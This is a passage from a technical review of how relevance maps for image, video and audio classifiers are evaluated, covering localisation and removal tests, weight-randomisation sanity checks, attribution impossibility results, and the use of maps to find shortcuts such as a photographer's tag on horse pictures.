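Localisation tests compare a map with an annotation and don't require masking. Besides the pointing score, which uses only a map's highest point, researchers use two measures that cover more of the map. Intersection over union is the area shared by the annotation and the highest-ranked part of the map, such as the top 25%, divided by the total area the two cover. The other measure is the share of positive relevance that falls inside the annotation.

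All of these assume that the model uses the annotated object and not a shortcut. Even a model that uses the object may need only part of it, such as a bird's beak. A map that fills the whole bird then gets a higher overlap score than a more accurate map that marks only the beak. The assumption is most reasonable when the task gives the model little else to rely on.

Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, chose their tasks for this reason. Each one asks a network to detect or count a particular sound, and the times of that sound are known:

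- In recordings of people reading aloud, the network detects the word "little".
- In recordings from AudioSet, a large collection of everyday sounds, the network detects speech, music or dogs.
- In artificial sequences of ten drum hits, the network counts the kick drums, of which there are between zero and five.

To make a map, the software divides the recording into segments of 100 milliseconds. It replaces random blocks of one, three or five segments with silence or noise until 20%, 30% or 40% of the recording is masked. After making about 3,000 masked versions, it fits a simpler model, called a surrogate, that predicts the network's output from which segments were masked. Bolaños and colleagues compared three surrogates: a linear regression similar to LIME, a linear model with KernelSHAP's weights, and a random forest. The relevance scores are the coefficients in the linear models, while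 in the random forest they depend on how much each segment contributes to the trees' predictions.

The measure of success was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the map gives a higher score to a randomly chosen segment inside the event than to a randomly chosen one outside it. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 and perfect scores give 1.

The random forest did best on every task. Bolaños and colleagues suggest that linear models can't represent how segments work together, a limitation LIME shares. For the word "little", all the surrogates scored close to a perfect 1, probably because the network needed the whole word to distinguish it from others. Hiding segments with noise worked better for the drums, while silence worked better for the AudioSet sounds.

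The drum scores were lower at first, but the annotations covered the whole of each kick, including its nearly silent end. When Bolaños and colleagues counted only the first quarter of a second of each kick, the best score rose almost to 1 and the order of the methods stayed the same. This supports using imprecise annotations to rank methods, at least on this dataset.

The results come from 44 to 71 recordings per task, all of which the network had classified correctly. For the AudioSet sounds, the researchers also kept only the half that the network classified most confidently. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how well the methods explain mistakes, which are often what a user most wants to understand.

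### When removal and annotations disagree

Bolaños and colleagues also tried a removal test, in which they hid the highest-ranked segments and measured how far the network's score fell. On the drum recordings, the SHAP maps ranked first in this test but last when judged against the annotations. The disagreement remained whether they hid 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the recording. They conclude that the removal test can't replace annotations.

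That is reasonable if the goal is to find the kicks, but it doesn't show which ranking better reflects the network. The answer "three kicks" also depends on the other seven hits not being kicks, so the network may use segments outside the annotated times. The removal test hides segments the same way the methods do.

The low test scores also don't show that Shapley values work badly on sound, because the relevance scores tested may be quite far from the true Shapley values. KernelSHAP gives the most weight to masks that hide almost nothing or almost everything, but these masks hid 20% to 40% of the input. Bolaños and colleagues also dropped KernelSHAP's requirement that the fit match the network's output when everything is hidden, because the requirement made the results worse.

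### A cough as a planted shortcut

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by deliberately giving a network a shortcut. Bolaños and colleagues added a cough at a random point in every "happy" recording in a set of acted conversations, then trained a network to recognise four emotions. Its AUC for "happy" was 0.943, compared with 0.761 for a network trained on the original recordings. This large gain is good evidence that the network had learned to use the coughs.

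The random forest maps located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92. In one example, the researchers mapped the relevance scores of both networks for the same coughing recording. Relevance was highest on the cough for the network trained with coughs and on the word "great" for the other network, which also had smaller peaks at "right", "fully approve" and "wonderful".

The result is convincing because the two networks were given the same sound and differed only in their training. The second network's map also assigned some relevance to the cough, perhaps because coughs were rare in its training data, so a small peak on an unusual sound is weak evidence of a shortcut. The test is easier than many real cases because a cough is short and distinct, while a background hum would spread over every segment.

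### Suppressor variables

A model can depend on a part of its input that contains no information about the class, using it to cancel noise elsewhere. Such a part is called a suppressor variable. Bolaños and colleagues mention this dependence as another reason to distrust removal tests.

Suppose one microphone records a machine together with traffic, and another records only the traffic. The machine's signal s is +1 when it is faulty and −1 when it is healthy, and the traffic noise is n:

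x1 = s + n

x2 = n

f = x1 − x2 = s

The classifier is always right, and it needs both microphones. On its own, x2 contains no information about the fault, because the traffic is the same whether or not the machine is faulty. With s = 1 and n = 3, the input is (4, 3) and the score is 1. Gradient times input gives the map (4, −3), so the traffic microphone gets almost as much relevance as the machine microphone, with the opposite sign.

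A removal test also shows that x2 matters. If the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3, setting x2 to 0 reduces accuracy from 100% to about 63%. Retraining doesn't help, because a new network can't do better with x1 alone. A localisation test would instead give a lower score to any map that gave relevance to x2, because the fault is audible only in x1 and an annotator would therefore mark x1.

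Each test gives the correct result for a different question. The model uses x2, so a faithful map should mark it. But a reader who assumes that every marked part contains signs of the class would look for the fault in a recording of traffic. The removal test is misleading here only if someone uses it to locate information about the class.

### Which controls a test needs

Every evaluation needs a random map for comparison, because a map's score means little without the score of a map that ignores the model. Song and colleagues' results show that the random map should have the same texture as the maps under test. For example, a method that removes large blocks should be compared with random blocks, because scattered pixels are too easy to beat.

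Localisation tests also need a centre map as a control, which gives the highest scores to the middle of the picture. This map can do well because people usually point the camera at the thing they want to film. On the hand and object annotations that Trędowicz and colleagues used, the centre map's pointing score was 0.70, compared with 0.66 for Layer-CAM and 0.44 for random scores. With only the random map as a control, Layer-CAM would have seemed to locate the objects fairly well.

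A third useful control depends on the input but not on the model, such as Hooker and colleagues' edge filter for pictures or a map of loudness for sound. Becker and colleagues, for example, compared removing the most relevant samples with removing the loudest ones. These controls show whether a map does better than a guess made without the model. A separate check, replacing the model's weights with random ones, shows whether the map depends on what the model has learned.

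## Why can a convincing map mislead?

A map that marks the bird in a photograph looks right, but an edge detector would mark the bird too. This simple program draws a line wherever the brightness changes sharply, and it uses no classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared edge pictures with an image classifier's relevance maps and found that some of the maps were strikingly similar to the edge pictures. They warn of confirmation bias, because people who expect the classifier to use the bird may accept highlighted edges as an explanation.

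### Maps from networks with random weights

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether maps depend on what a network has learned. In the weight test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down to the pixels, and compared the map after each step with the original. In the label test, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only guess the labels of new pictures, so its maps should differ from those of a properly trained one.

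The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to 0 at every ReLU during the backward pass. In the two-pixel network at (3, 1), the gradient is +1 at h1 and −1 at h2. Guided backpropagation replaces the −1 with 0, and h1 passes 1 to each pixel, so the map is (1, 1). If the output were f = h1 − 7·h2, the class score would fall from 2 to −10 and the gradient would change from (0, 2) to (−6, 8), but guided backpropagation would still give (1, 1).

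The guided backpropagation maps of Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, stayed the same even when all its weights were randomized. A network trained on shuffled labels still produced maps with positive relevance across most of a handwritten digit. The first result also matters for video, because SWAG-V takes its pixel scores from guided backpropagation.

Maps from gradient times input and integrated gradients still showed the shape of the bird after several blocks of Inception v3 had random weights. The sizes of the scores stayed similar, but the signs were scrambled. When Adebayo and colleagues took the signs into account, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about 0 almost as soon as the top layers were random. The shape survives because both methods multiply by the pixel values. A picture multiplied by random numbers still looks like the picture, especially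 if the background pixels are 0, since their scores stay 0.

Even a plain gradient map can show edges when the network has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU at each position and a final sum. In this network, a pixel's gradient depends only on the filter and on which nearby ReLUs are on. In a uniform area of the image, the ReLUs are all in the same state, so the gradient is the same throughout the area. The pattern of active ReLUs changes at an edge, so the edge appears in the map even if the filter is random.

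### Does the result depend on the task?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a method can fail the weight test because of the pictures used in it. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a trained network's map should mark the digit, and a random network's map may well mark it too. The two maps then look alike even if the method depends on the network. ImageNet photographs raise a similar problem because many show one object in the centre.

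Researchers designed tasks in which a trained and an untrained network should have different maps. In one task, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to a picture of a digit. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition, and each reached 99% accuracy. The guided backpropagation maps marked the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second, and so did the plain gradient maps.

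In another task, a network was given extra training to name whichever of two small side-by-side photographs came from a certain group of classes. It reached about 77% accuracy. For an espresso beside a baboon, its maps marked only the espresso, while the maps of a random network and of a network without the extra training marked both pictures.

These experiments refute the claim that guided backpropagation is always independent of the model, but the evidence consists of example maps, with no measure of how similar they are. For an ordinary photograph with one central object, a guided backpropagation map can still look the same whether or not the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a map should depend on the model, but conclude that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones, since both methods pass it on a suitable task.

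### Noise gets the best score

The weight test also depends on how researchers measure the similarity of two maps. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch. One of its factors is

(2·σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much the scores vary within each patch, σ_AB measures how far they vary together, and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is 0.01, two identical patches get 1, while two patches of unrelated noise get about 0.005. Low similarity counts as success in the weight test, so a method that ignored the network and drew fresh noise every time would get an almost perfect score. Gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives gradient maps an advantage.

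Binder and colleagues add that a faithful map shouldn't always change much when layers are randomised. If only the upper layers are random, the lower layers still respond to the same parts of the picture. A pixel they don't respond to can't affect the layers above, so it should score about 0 before and after. In VGG-16 with random weights above layer 12, LRP maps still marked faces and the outline of a fish, and left a lake and some grass unmarked. In ResNet-34, which has skip connections that carry signals around a layer unchanged, randomising one layer left the class scores strongly correlated with the original ones.

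This explains why a good method's maps might change little in the early steps of the test, but not why the guided backpropagation maps still hadn't changed at the last step, when Adebayo and colleagues had randomised every layer.

Binder and colleagues also compared the weight test with a removal test on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, in which they blurred the 30 highest-ranked patches of each picture one after another. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, although guided backpropagation had done worse than all three on the weight test. Song and colleagues found that removal tests have their own bias, towards smooth maps, which may explain part of the difference. Several members of Binder's team had helped to develop LRP, but they make only the modest recommendation that the weight test be used to check whether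 a map changes at all, and not to rank the methods that pass.

That is sensible because Grad-CAM passed the test even though its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals, measured by SSIM, as those of the two methods that failed. Grad-CAM also did badly when Paissan and colleagues ran a similar test on a sound classifier. Binder and colleagues cite work by Kokhlikyan and colleagues in which the same methods got very different results on the test when the model and the task changed.

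### Repairing the weight test

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposed two new versions of the test. One averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the picture before comparing it, so that noise in the map isn't mistaken for sensitivity to the model. As expected, the gradient methods did worse on this version, while guided backpropagation and LRP's z+ rule were barely affected. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. If the averaging removed most of the noise, then noise explains only a small part of the differences between methods.

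The other version measures how varied the scores are in each map, using the entropy of their histogram, rather than comparing maps directly. It then checks whether the entropy rises when all the network's weights are random. A method that always produces noise gains nothing here, because its maps are equally varied before and after. However, a histogram ignores position, so if all the relevance moved from the bird to the sky with the same values, this version would register no change. No method did best on every combination of network and dataset that Hedström and colleagues tried.

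Researchers still use the original test. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, includes both the test and later criticism of it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to a new image transformer that produces its own maps. The maps before and after randomisation were more similar by Pearson correlation, which uses the sizes of the scores, than by rank correlation, which uses only their order. The choice of measure can therefore make the same maps look more or less sensitive to the model.

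### The same prediction with a different map

A map can also change when nothing relevant does. Suppose a network computes f = x1 + x2. At (3, 1) the class score is 4, and gradient times input gives the map (3, 1). Someone then changes the image format so that every pixel value is 1 higher, and subtracts 2 in the network's bias to compensate:

f = x1 + x2 − 2

The same picture is now (4, 2), and its class score is still 4. The gradient is still (1, 1), but gradient times input is now (4, 2), so the first pixel has twice the relevance of the second instead of three times.

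*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) compared two versions of a network for handwritten digits. One took pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other took values from −1 to 0, with biases adjusted so that both gave the same output for every digit. The gradient and guided backpropagation produced identical maps for both versions, but gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline produced different ones. SmoothGrad's maps matched only when the method it was averaging produced matching maps.

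Integrated gradients passed with a black baseline, because the value of black shifts along with the pixel values. In the small example, if black was 0 in the old format, it is 1 in the new one, and the map is (4 − 1, 2 − 1) = (3, 1) again. But a black baseline protects only against some shifts. When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkered pattern to every picture and adjusted the biases to cancel it, the integrated gradients maps changed with every baseline they tried. Only PatternAttribution, a relative of deep Taylor decomposition that chooses its root points based on how the data vary, gave the same map as before.

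The methods that failed can be defended on the grounds that each map is a correct calculation from a different starting point. Gradient times input treats 0 as the absence of information, and the shift changes what 0 stands for. In the first version of the digit network, 0 is the black background. In the second, 0 is the white of the digit, so the strokes score nothing and only darker pixels can have relevance. But a reader who sees only the coloured overlay, and doesn't know how the software coded the pixels, can't tell which starting point was used.

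Kindermans and colleagues note that first normalising the data to undo the shift would fix many of these failures. They worry more about audio, where people can't easily see that a map is wrong.

### Small changes in the picture

Changes too small to see can also alter a map. In the two-pixel network, both hidden units are on at (1.01, 1), the class score is 2 and the gradient is (0, 2). At (0.99, 1), the second unit is off and the gradient is (1, 1), although the class score has only fallen to 1.99.

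| Method | Map at (1.01, 1) | Map at (0.99, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (0, 2) | (0.99, 1) |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | (0, 2) | (0.99, 1) |
| LRP, z+ rule | (1.00, 1.00) | (0.99, 1.00) |
| Occlusion with a baseline of 0 | (1.00, 2.00) | (0.99, 1.99) |

Occlusion is stable because it only subtracts class scores, and a ReLU network's class score changes continuously with its input. The gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. Integrated gradients usually softens these jumps by averaging gradients along a path, but here the second unit stays on along one path and stays off along the other. The z+ rule is stable because it leaves out the second unit, but it therefore also leaves out the evidence against the class.

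A real network has millions of units, so each switch has a much smaller effect, but many units switch at once. Even the faint noise in Gibaru and Nyiri's test switched enough of them to change the gradient-times-input maps slightly. Hedström and colleagues offer indirect evidence about stronger noise. Their results for gradient methods changed steeply at first as they averaged over more noisy copies, then levelled off at about 50 copies, so a map from a single copy can be a poor guide to the average.

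People can also deliberately alter a map without changing the prediction. Earlier studies showed this for images, and *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models* (Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski, 2026) showed it for sound.

### What a relevance score can't guarantee

Some failures would remain even with perfect computation. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider a user who wants to know what happens to the output if a pixel changes by up to some amount δ. The user may be asking whether a brighter pixel would raise the class score, or whether the network responds at all to a watermark on an X-ray. The user sees only the relevance scores. The proof has four premises:

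1. The scores add up to the class score minus the average class score over the baseline. This is completeness, as Sundararajan and colleagues defined it, extended to a baseline that may consist of many pictures.
2. If the network is a sum of separate functions, one for each pixel, then each pixel's score is what it would be if its own function were the whole network. Bilodeau and colleagues call this linearity.
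3. The baseline includes values further than δ from the pixel's actual value. A black baseline meets this condition for any pixel that isn't nearly black.
4. The network belongs to a family flexible enough to behave in one way near the picture and in another way further off. ReLU networks of moderate size do.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values satisfy the first two premises. An example with one pixel is enough to show the consequence. The pixel's value is 1, its baseline is 0 and δ = 0.2. Completeness requires its relevance score to be f(1) − f(0). Each network's output follows straight lines between its four values in the table.

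| Network | f(0) | f(0.8) | f(1) | f(1.2) | Effect of a slightly brighter pixel | Relevance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | output rises | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 | output falls | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | none | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | output rises | 0 |

A, B and C have the same score, although brightening the pixel affects each one's output differently. A and D behave identically for inputs near the picture, but their scores differ because their outputs at the baseline differ. The example also applies to full pictures because, by linearity, adding pixels that the network doesn't use leaves the first pixel's score unchanged.

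A general theorem shows that any relevance score is compatible with any behaviour of the network near the picture. Suppose a user must use the score to tell whether a network's output rises or falls as a pixel gets brighter. In the worst case, the user's rates of correct answers for the two kinds of network add up to no more than 1, which a coin toss also achieves. So brightening a pixel with a positive score might not raise the class score, and the network might still use a watermark that scores 0.

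### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns small changes to the picture. In the table, the relevance score still equals the effect of replacing the pixel with the baseline, which is useful to know. With many pixels, the score matches that effect less closely, because Shapley values average the effect over many combinations of hidden pixels.

Methods that don't satisfy the premises can do better on particular questions. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for small enough changes to a pixel, the plain gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to it. For larger changes, they recommend making the change and running the model many times, which is similar to occlusion. Most methods also work on linear models, which fail the fourth premise.

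The theorem is also about the worst case, and training might seldom produce networks like B or D. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues consider the simple models f(x) = a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a bell curve. They state that at x = 1 the relevance score and the slope have opposite signs for at least a quarter of these models. However, their condition on the baseline seems too loose. With n = 2, the signs differ for about 31% of the models if the baseline is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal chances, but for only about 2% if it is always 0.8, which the condition also allows. The claim is plausible for baselines far from the input, but not for every baseline the condition allows.

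The paper also tested how well the methods predict the effect of changing one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, using ten trained networks for each dataset. Integrated gradients and Shapley values were close to guessing. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on tables of data with a few features, but on images every method was comparable to guessing. The image test changed single pixels, whereas people read maps by region, so it is weaker evidence against the maps than it first appears. The theorem also covers groups of pixels, though, so the worst case applies to regions too.

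Neighbouring pixels often carry nearly the same information. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete. Suppose retraining can produce either of two equally accurate networks, one that relies on the left pixel of a pair and one that relies on the right. A faithful ranking changes from one network to the other, while a stable ranking is wrong about one of them unless it leaves the pair unranked, which makes it incomplete. The paper works out the consequences for decision trees and a form of linear regression, not for image networks. The result doesn't prevent a map from being faithful to one particular network, which is what most relevance maps are for.

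### How often do methods disagree?

Different methods often produce different maps for the same network and input. Buck and colleagues describe this as routine in work on sound and say there is no accepted way to decide which map to trust. Few studies of images, video or sound seem to count how often methods disagree, but existing comparisons give a minimum. If one method's highest point falls on the object in 93% of pictures and another's in 64% of the same pictures, their highest points must differ in at least 29% of them. The table applies this calculation to results from *HiLRP*, from Gaya-Morey and colleagues, and from Trędowicz and colleagues.

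| Inputs and network | Question | Answer is yes | Minimum disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 photographs, ViT-B | Is the highest point on the object? | Grad-CAM 93%, attention rollout 64% | 29% |
| 30 video clips, TANet | Is the highest point on the person? | RISE 40%, Grad-CAM 13% | 27% |
| 300 video clips, VideoMamba | Does the first frame rank highest? | Layer-CAM 89.3%, READ 6.7% | 82.6% |

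The true rates may be higher, because two methods can both mark the person but highlight different parts of the body. But the table deliberately uses pairs with large differences, so other pairs may agree more often. For sound, the results of Buck and colleagues imply that Grad-CAM and occlusion ranked the frequency bands differently on at least one type of machine. Grad-CAM's ranking there conflicted with the effect of removing the bands, while occlusion's ranking agreed with that effect on every machine.

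Two maps can differ and both be correct. For example, the gradient and occlusion gave different maps for the two-pixel network because they measure different things. But if two programs estimate Shapley values for the same regions and baseline and their maps differ, at least one estimate is inaccurate.

Agreement between two maps can also mislead. In the weight test on Inception v3, the similarity curves of gradient times input and integrated gradients coincided on several measures. Both methods multiply a gradient by the pixel values, or by their difference from a baseline that is often 0, so both maps can change if the software represents black with a different number. Matching maps are better evidence when the methods have less in common, such as when one uses a backward pass and the other uses occlusion.

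## Do highlighted regions help people?

A relevance map can be faithful to a model and still be useless to the person looking at it. Whether it helps depends on what they use it for. Someone checking whether a classifier relies on a shortcut needs a map that reflects the model, however odd it looks. Someone looking for a fault in ten seconds of machine noise can use any map that points to the part they should check. A map helps people decide whether to trust a prediction if they accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones when they see it.

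### A source tag on pictures of horses

The best-known shortcut that a relevance map has revealed comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that summarises small patches of a picture and passes the summary to a linear classifier. Their average precision for horses was similar, at 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier, so nothing in the test results looked suspicious.

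The network's LRP maps marked the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's maps mostly marked a photographer's source tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed the problem in almost a decade.

When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier's output changed from "car" to "horse". These edits are the strongest evidence that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag, and the researchers used the map to decide what to edit.

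Deep networks can learn this shortcut too. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) examines a VGG-16 network trained on the same dataset, using a version of LRP that gives each pixel a range of possible scores. The tag in a horse picture had high relevance even at the low end of that range.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also measured how much each classifier relied on an object's surroundings, by dividing the average positive relevance outside the object's box by the average inside it. The Fisher vector classifier usually had the higher ratio. It recognised boats mainly by the water, and labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane". But a high ratio doesn't always indicate such a shortcut. The deep network also had high ratios for chairs, tables and sofas, which often appear together.

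### Sorting the maps of a whole dataset

Nobody can study thousands of maps one by one, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts them:

1. The software makes a relevance map for every picture of a class.
2. It groups similar maps by spectral clustering, a method that uses the eigenvalues of a matrix of similarities to estimate how many distinct groups there are.
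3. A person looks at examples from each group and decides whether the classifier's strategy is acceptable.

For horses, the Fisher vector classifier's maps fell into four groups: horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, the tag in upright pictures, and the tag in wide pictures. The last two groups reflected the same shortcut.

SpRAy also found a shortcut in the deep network that the researchers had missed when they inspected maps for all 20 classes. The network needed square pictures, so the software filled the missing strips by repeating pixels from the border. In aeroplane pictures the strips were usually plain blue, and the network had learned to use them. Changing how the software filled the strips strongly affected the network's output.

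This is good evidence that sorting relevance maps can reveal something unexpected. But the tag and the strips each appear in roughly the same place from picture to picture, which makes their maps easy to group. A shortcut that appears somewhere different in every picture would probably be harder to find this way.

### When nobody suspects the shortcut

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether maps help people find a shortcut they don't already know to look for. As the shortcut, they planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. To check whether a network had learned the shortcut, they added it to pictures the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as relying on the shortcut if more than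 85% of its answers changed to the class where it was planted, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

The table gives their results for plain gradient maps and the tag. The scores are SSIM similarities, where 1 means identical. The "ideal map" marks only the tag.

| Comparison | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged pictures: map of a network that uses the tag, against the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
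| Tagged pictures: map of a normal network, against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Untagged pictures: maps of the two networks, against each other | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

The maps marked the tag whether or not the network used it. For dogs, the normal network's maps were even closer to the ideal map than those of the network with the shortcut. A reader could therefore easily conclude, wrongly, that a network relied on the tag. With the blurred background, all four map methods did poorly at showing that the network relied on the blur.

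The last row represents someone who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at ordinary pictures. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal the shortcut then. That is reasonable, because a map can't mark a tag that isn't in the picture, but the scores are weak evidence for it. They indicate weak similarity on the paper's scale, so the two networks' maps did differ. But separately trained networks often have different maps anyway, and SSIM is low for noisy maps.

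They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They told only one of two groups about possible shortcuts. Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, and others saw the training pictures that had most influenced the prediction. Others saw results from TCAV, which measures how strongly a concept chosen in advance, such as "tag", affects a class.

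| Explanation | Uninformed, normal classifier | Uninformed, shortcut | Informed, normal classifier | Informed, shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Prediction only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

These are median ratings. Only the informed people who used TCAV rejected the classifier with the shortcut. The uninformed people with SmoothGrad maps gave it a 3, compared with a 4 from those who saw only predictions, so the maps may have made people more cautious. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and it doesn't show that they found the fault. The medians are also somewhat erratic, since informed people without an explanation rated the faulty classifier higher than the normal one.

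*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare how well different types of explanation do this.

### Putting the marked sounds into words

A list of words is quicker to check than hundreds of sound clips. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, use maps to produce such a list. The procedure scores segments of 100 milliseconds with the random forest method that located the planted coughs, and then has four steps:

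1. The software keeps the top tenth of each recording and silences the rest.
2. Six audio-language models, which can describe sounds in words, describe what remains.
3. For each of the six, a language model condenses the descriptions of 30 clips into five concepts that recur in the class but not in other classes.
4. The software keeps a concept if at least three of the six sets of descriptions contain it.

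In one test, researchers trained classifiers on clips in which the target sound always occurred with a second sound. They measured recall on the target clips and on the non-target clips and averaged the two, both with the second sound in the target clips and without it.

| Target and second sound | Recall with second sound | Recall without it | Concepts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | laughter, applause |
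| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | male speech, car engine |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | speaking, water splashing |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

The drop in recall is direct evidence that the classifiers learned four of the five shortcuts. Three of them were clear from the concepts. Just one of the six audio-language models identified the wind, so the final list had only "continuous sound".

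How much the relevance maps contributed is less clear. The applause clips contained laughter, so descriptions of randomly chosen segments might have mentioned it too. The classifiers trained without the second sounds don't settle this, because the clips used to explain them had no laughter to describe. The dog clips are a better control, since they contained clocks and the list didn't mention clocks, but a ticking clock is easy to miss. Describing random segments of the same clips would show what the maps add.

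The procedure can also add sounds that were not in the original audio. For classifiers trained without laughter, the concepts for applause included "beep", which Bolaños and colleagues attribute to the silencing cutting music off abruptly.

### Reading speech from the cheeks

Maps can also suggest where to look for useful information. Most lip-reading software crops the video to the mouth. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Can We Read Speech Beyond the Lips?*, trained separate networks on different parts of the face to recognise 500 English words. Accuracy was 83.30% for the mouth, 62.49% for the cheeks and 48.33% for only the upper half of the face.

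This shows that the rest of the face contains information about speech, but not that a network given the whole face uses it. The researchers' first whole-face network concentrated on the lips. They then trained another with Cutout, which blanks out a random square of the face so that the network can't always rely on the mouth. The second network's guided backpropagation maps had more relevance on the cheeks and eyebrows.

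Those maps alone are weak evidence, because guided backpropagation can produce similar maps from an untrained network. Zhang and colleagues also tested both networks directly by sliding a 7 × 7 pixel mask over the face and measuring accuracy on the whole test set. Masking the lips lowered accuracy the most for both networks. Masking the cheeks and upper face also affected the Cutout network, which supports its maps.

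The largest drop in accuracy was about 40% for the network trained without Cutout and below 2% for the one trained with it. Part of this difference may arise because only the Cutout network was trained on faces with missing patches, so the size of the drop isn't a reliable measure of how much each network relies on the lips.

### Finding a fault in a machine recording

In *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection*, Elrashid, Deschênes and colleagues (2026) worked with ten-second recordings of an industrial wood planer. Their model is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a spectrogram and tries to reconstruct it. They trained it only on normal sounds, so a large reconstruction error suggests a fault, such as a stuck board. They also trained a masked autoencoder, which learns to fill in hidden patches.

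Experts marked the faulty intervals in 46 recordings by listening to them and inspecting the spectrograms. The researchers compared these intervals with the peaks in each map, second by second. They used the F-score, which combines the share of faulty seconds that the map flagged with the share of flagged seconds that were faulty. It was at most 0.63 for the masked autoencoder and 0.55 for the ordinary one. The team had excluded recordings in which the fault had no clear sound, so these 46 were among the easier ones.

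They also checked the maps against the model, by replacing the marked parts with the model's own reconstruction:

faithfulness = 1 − (error after replacement / error before replacement)

The score is the fraction by which the error falls, so a drop from 10 to 7 scores 0.3, and negative results count as 0. The most faithful map was the masked autoencoder's error map, which shows the reconstruction error in each cell of the spectrogram. The test strongly favours this map, because it directly removes much of the error when the cells that have the largest errors are replaced by their reconstructions. In one version of the test, the software replaced only segments that overlapped the experts' intervals, so the score depended partly on the annotations.

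The F-score is more useful to a mill worker who wants to know which second of a recording to listen to. But Elrashid and colleagues didn't measure whether the map helps workers find faults faster or miss fewer of them.

### Maps checked only against expectations

Heritage, Resti and colleagues (2026), in *XSQ-AST*, made relevance maps of synthetic speech for a transformer that rates sound quality. Forty listeners highlighted the flaws in 30 samples. The median correlation over time between the map and the listeners' highlights was 0.444 for attention rollout, 0.403 for a version of Grad-CAM and −0.020 for raw attention. Rollout and Grad-CAM were therefore a rough guide to the flaws, although the team had picked samples whose flaws were short and localised.

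Heritage and colleagues compared the maps with the listeners' responses but didn't mask the marked sounds to see whether the model's rating changed. Without that test, the comparison doesn't show whether a bad consonant caused the model's low rating, though an editor who only wants to find the consonant doesn't need to know this.

Speech emotion is a harder case because experts' expectations concern the whole voice. In *Beyond Saliency*, Nasr, Ren and Johnson (2025) took the five highest-scoring 0.15-second windows from each recording and measured their loudness, pitch and other properties that experts associate with emotions. In correctly classified recordings, the windows that LRP marked had an average loudness of 2.03 sones for anger and 0.19 for sadness.

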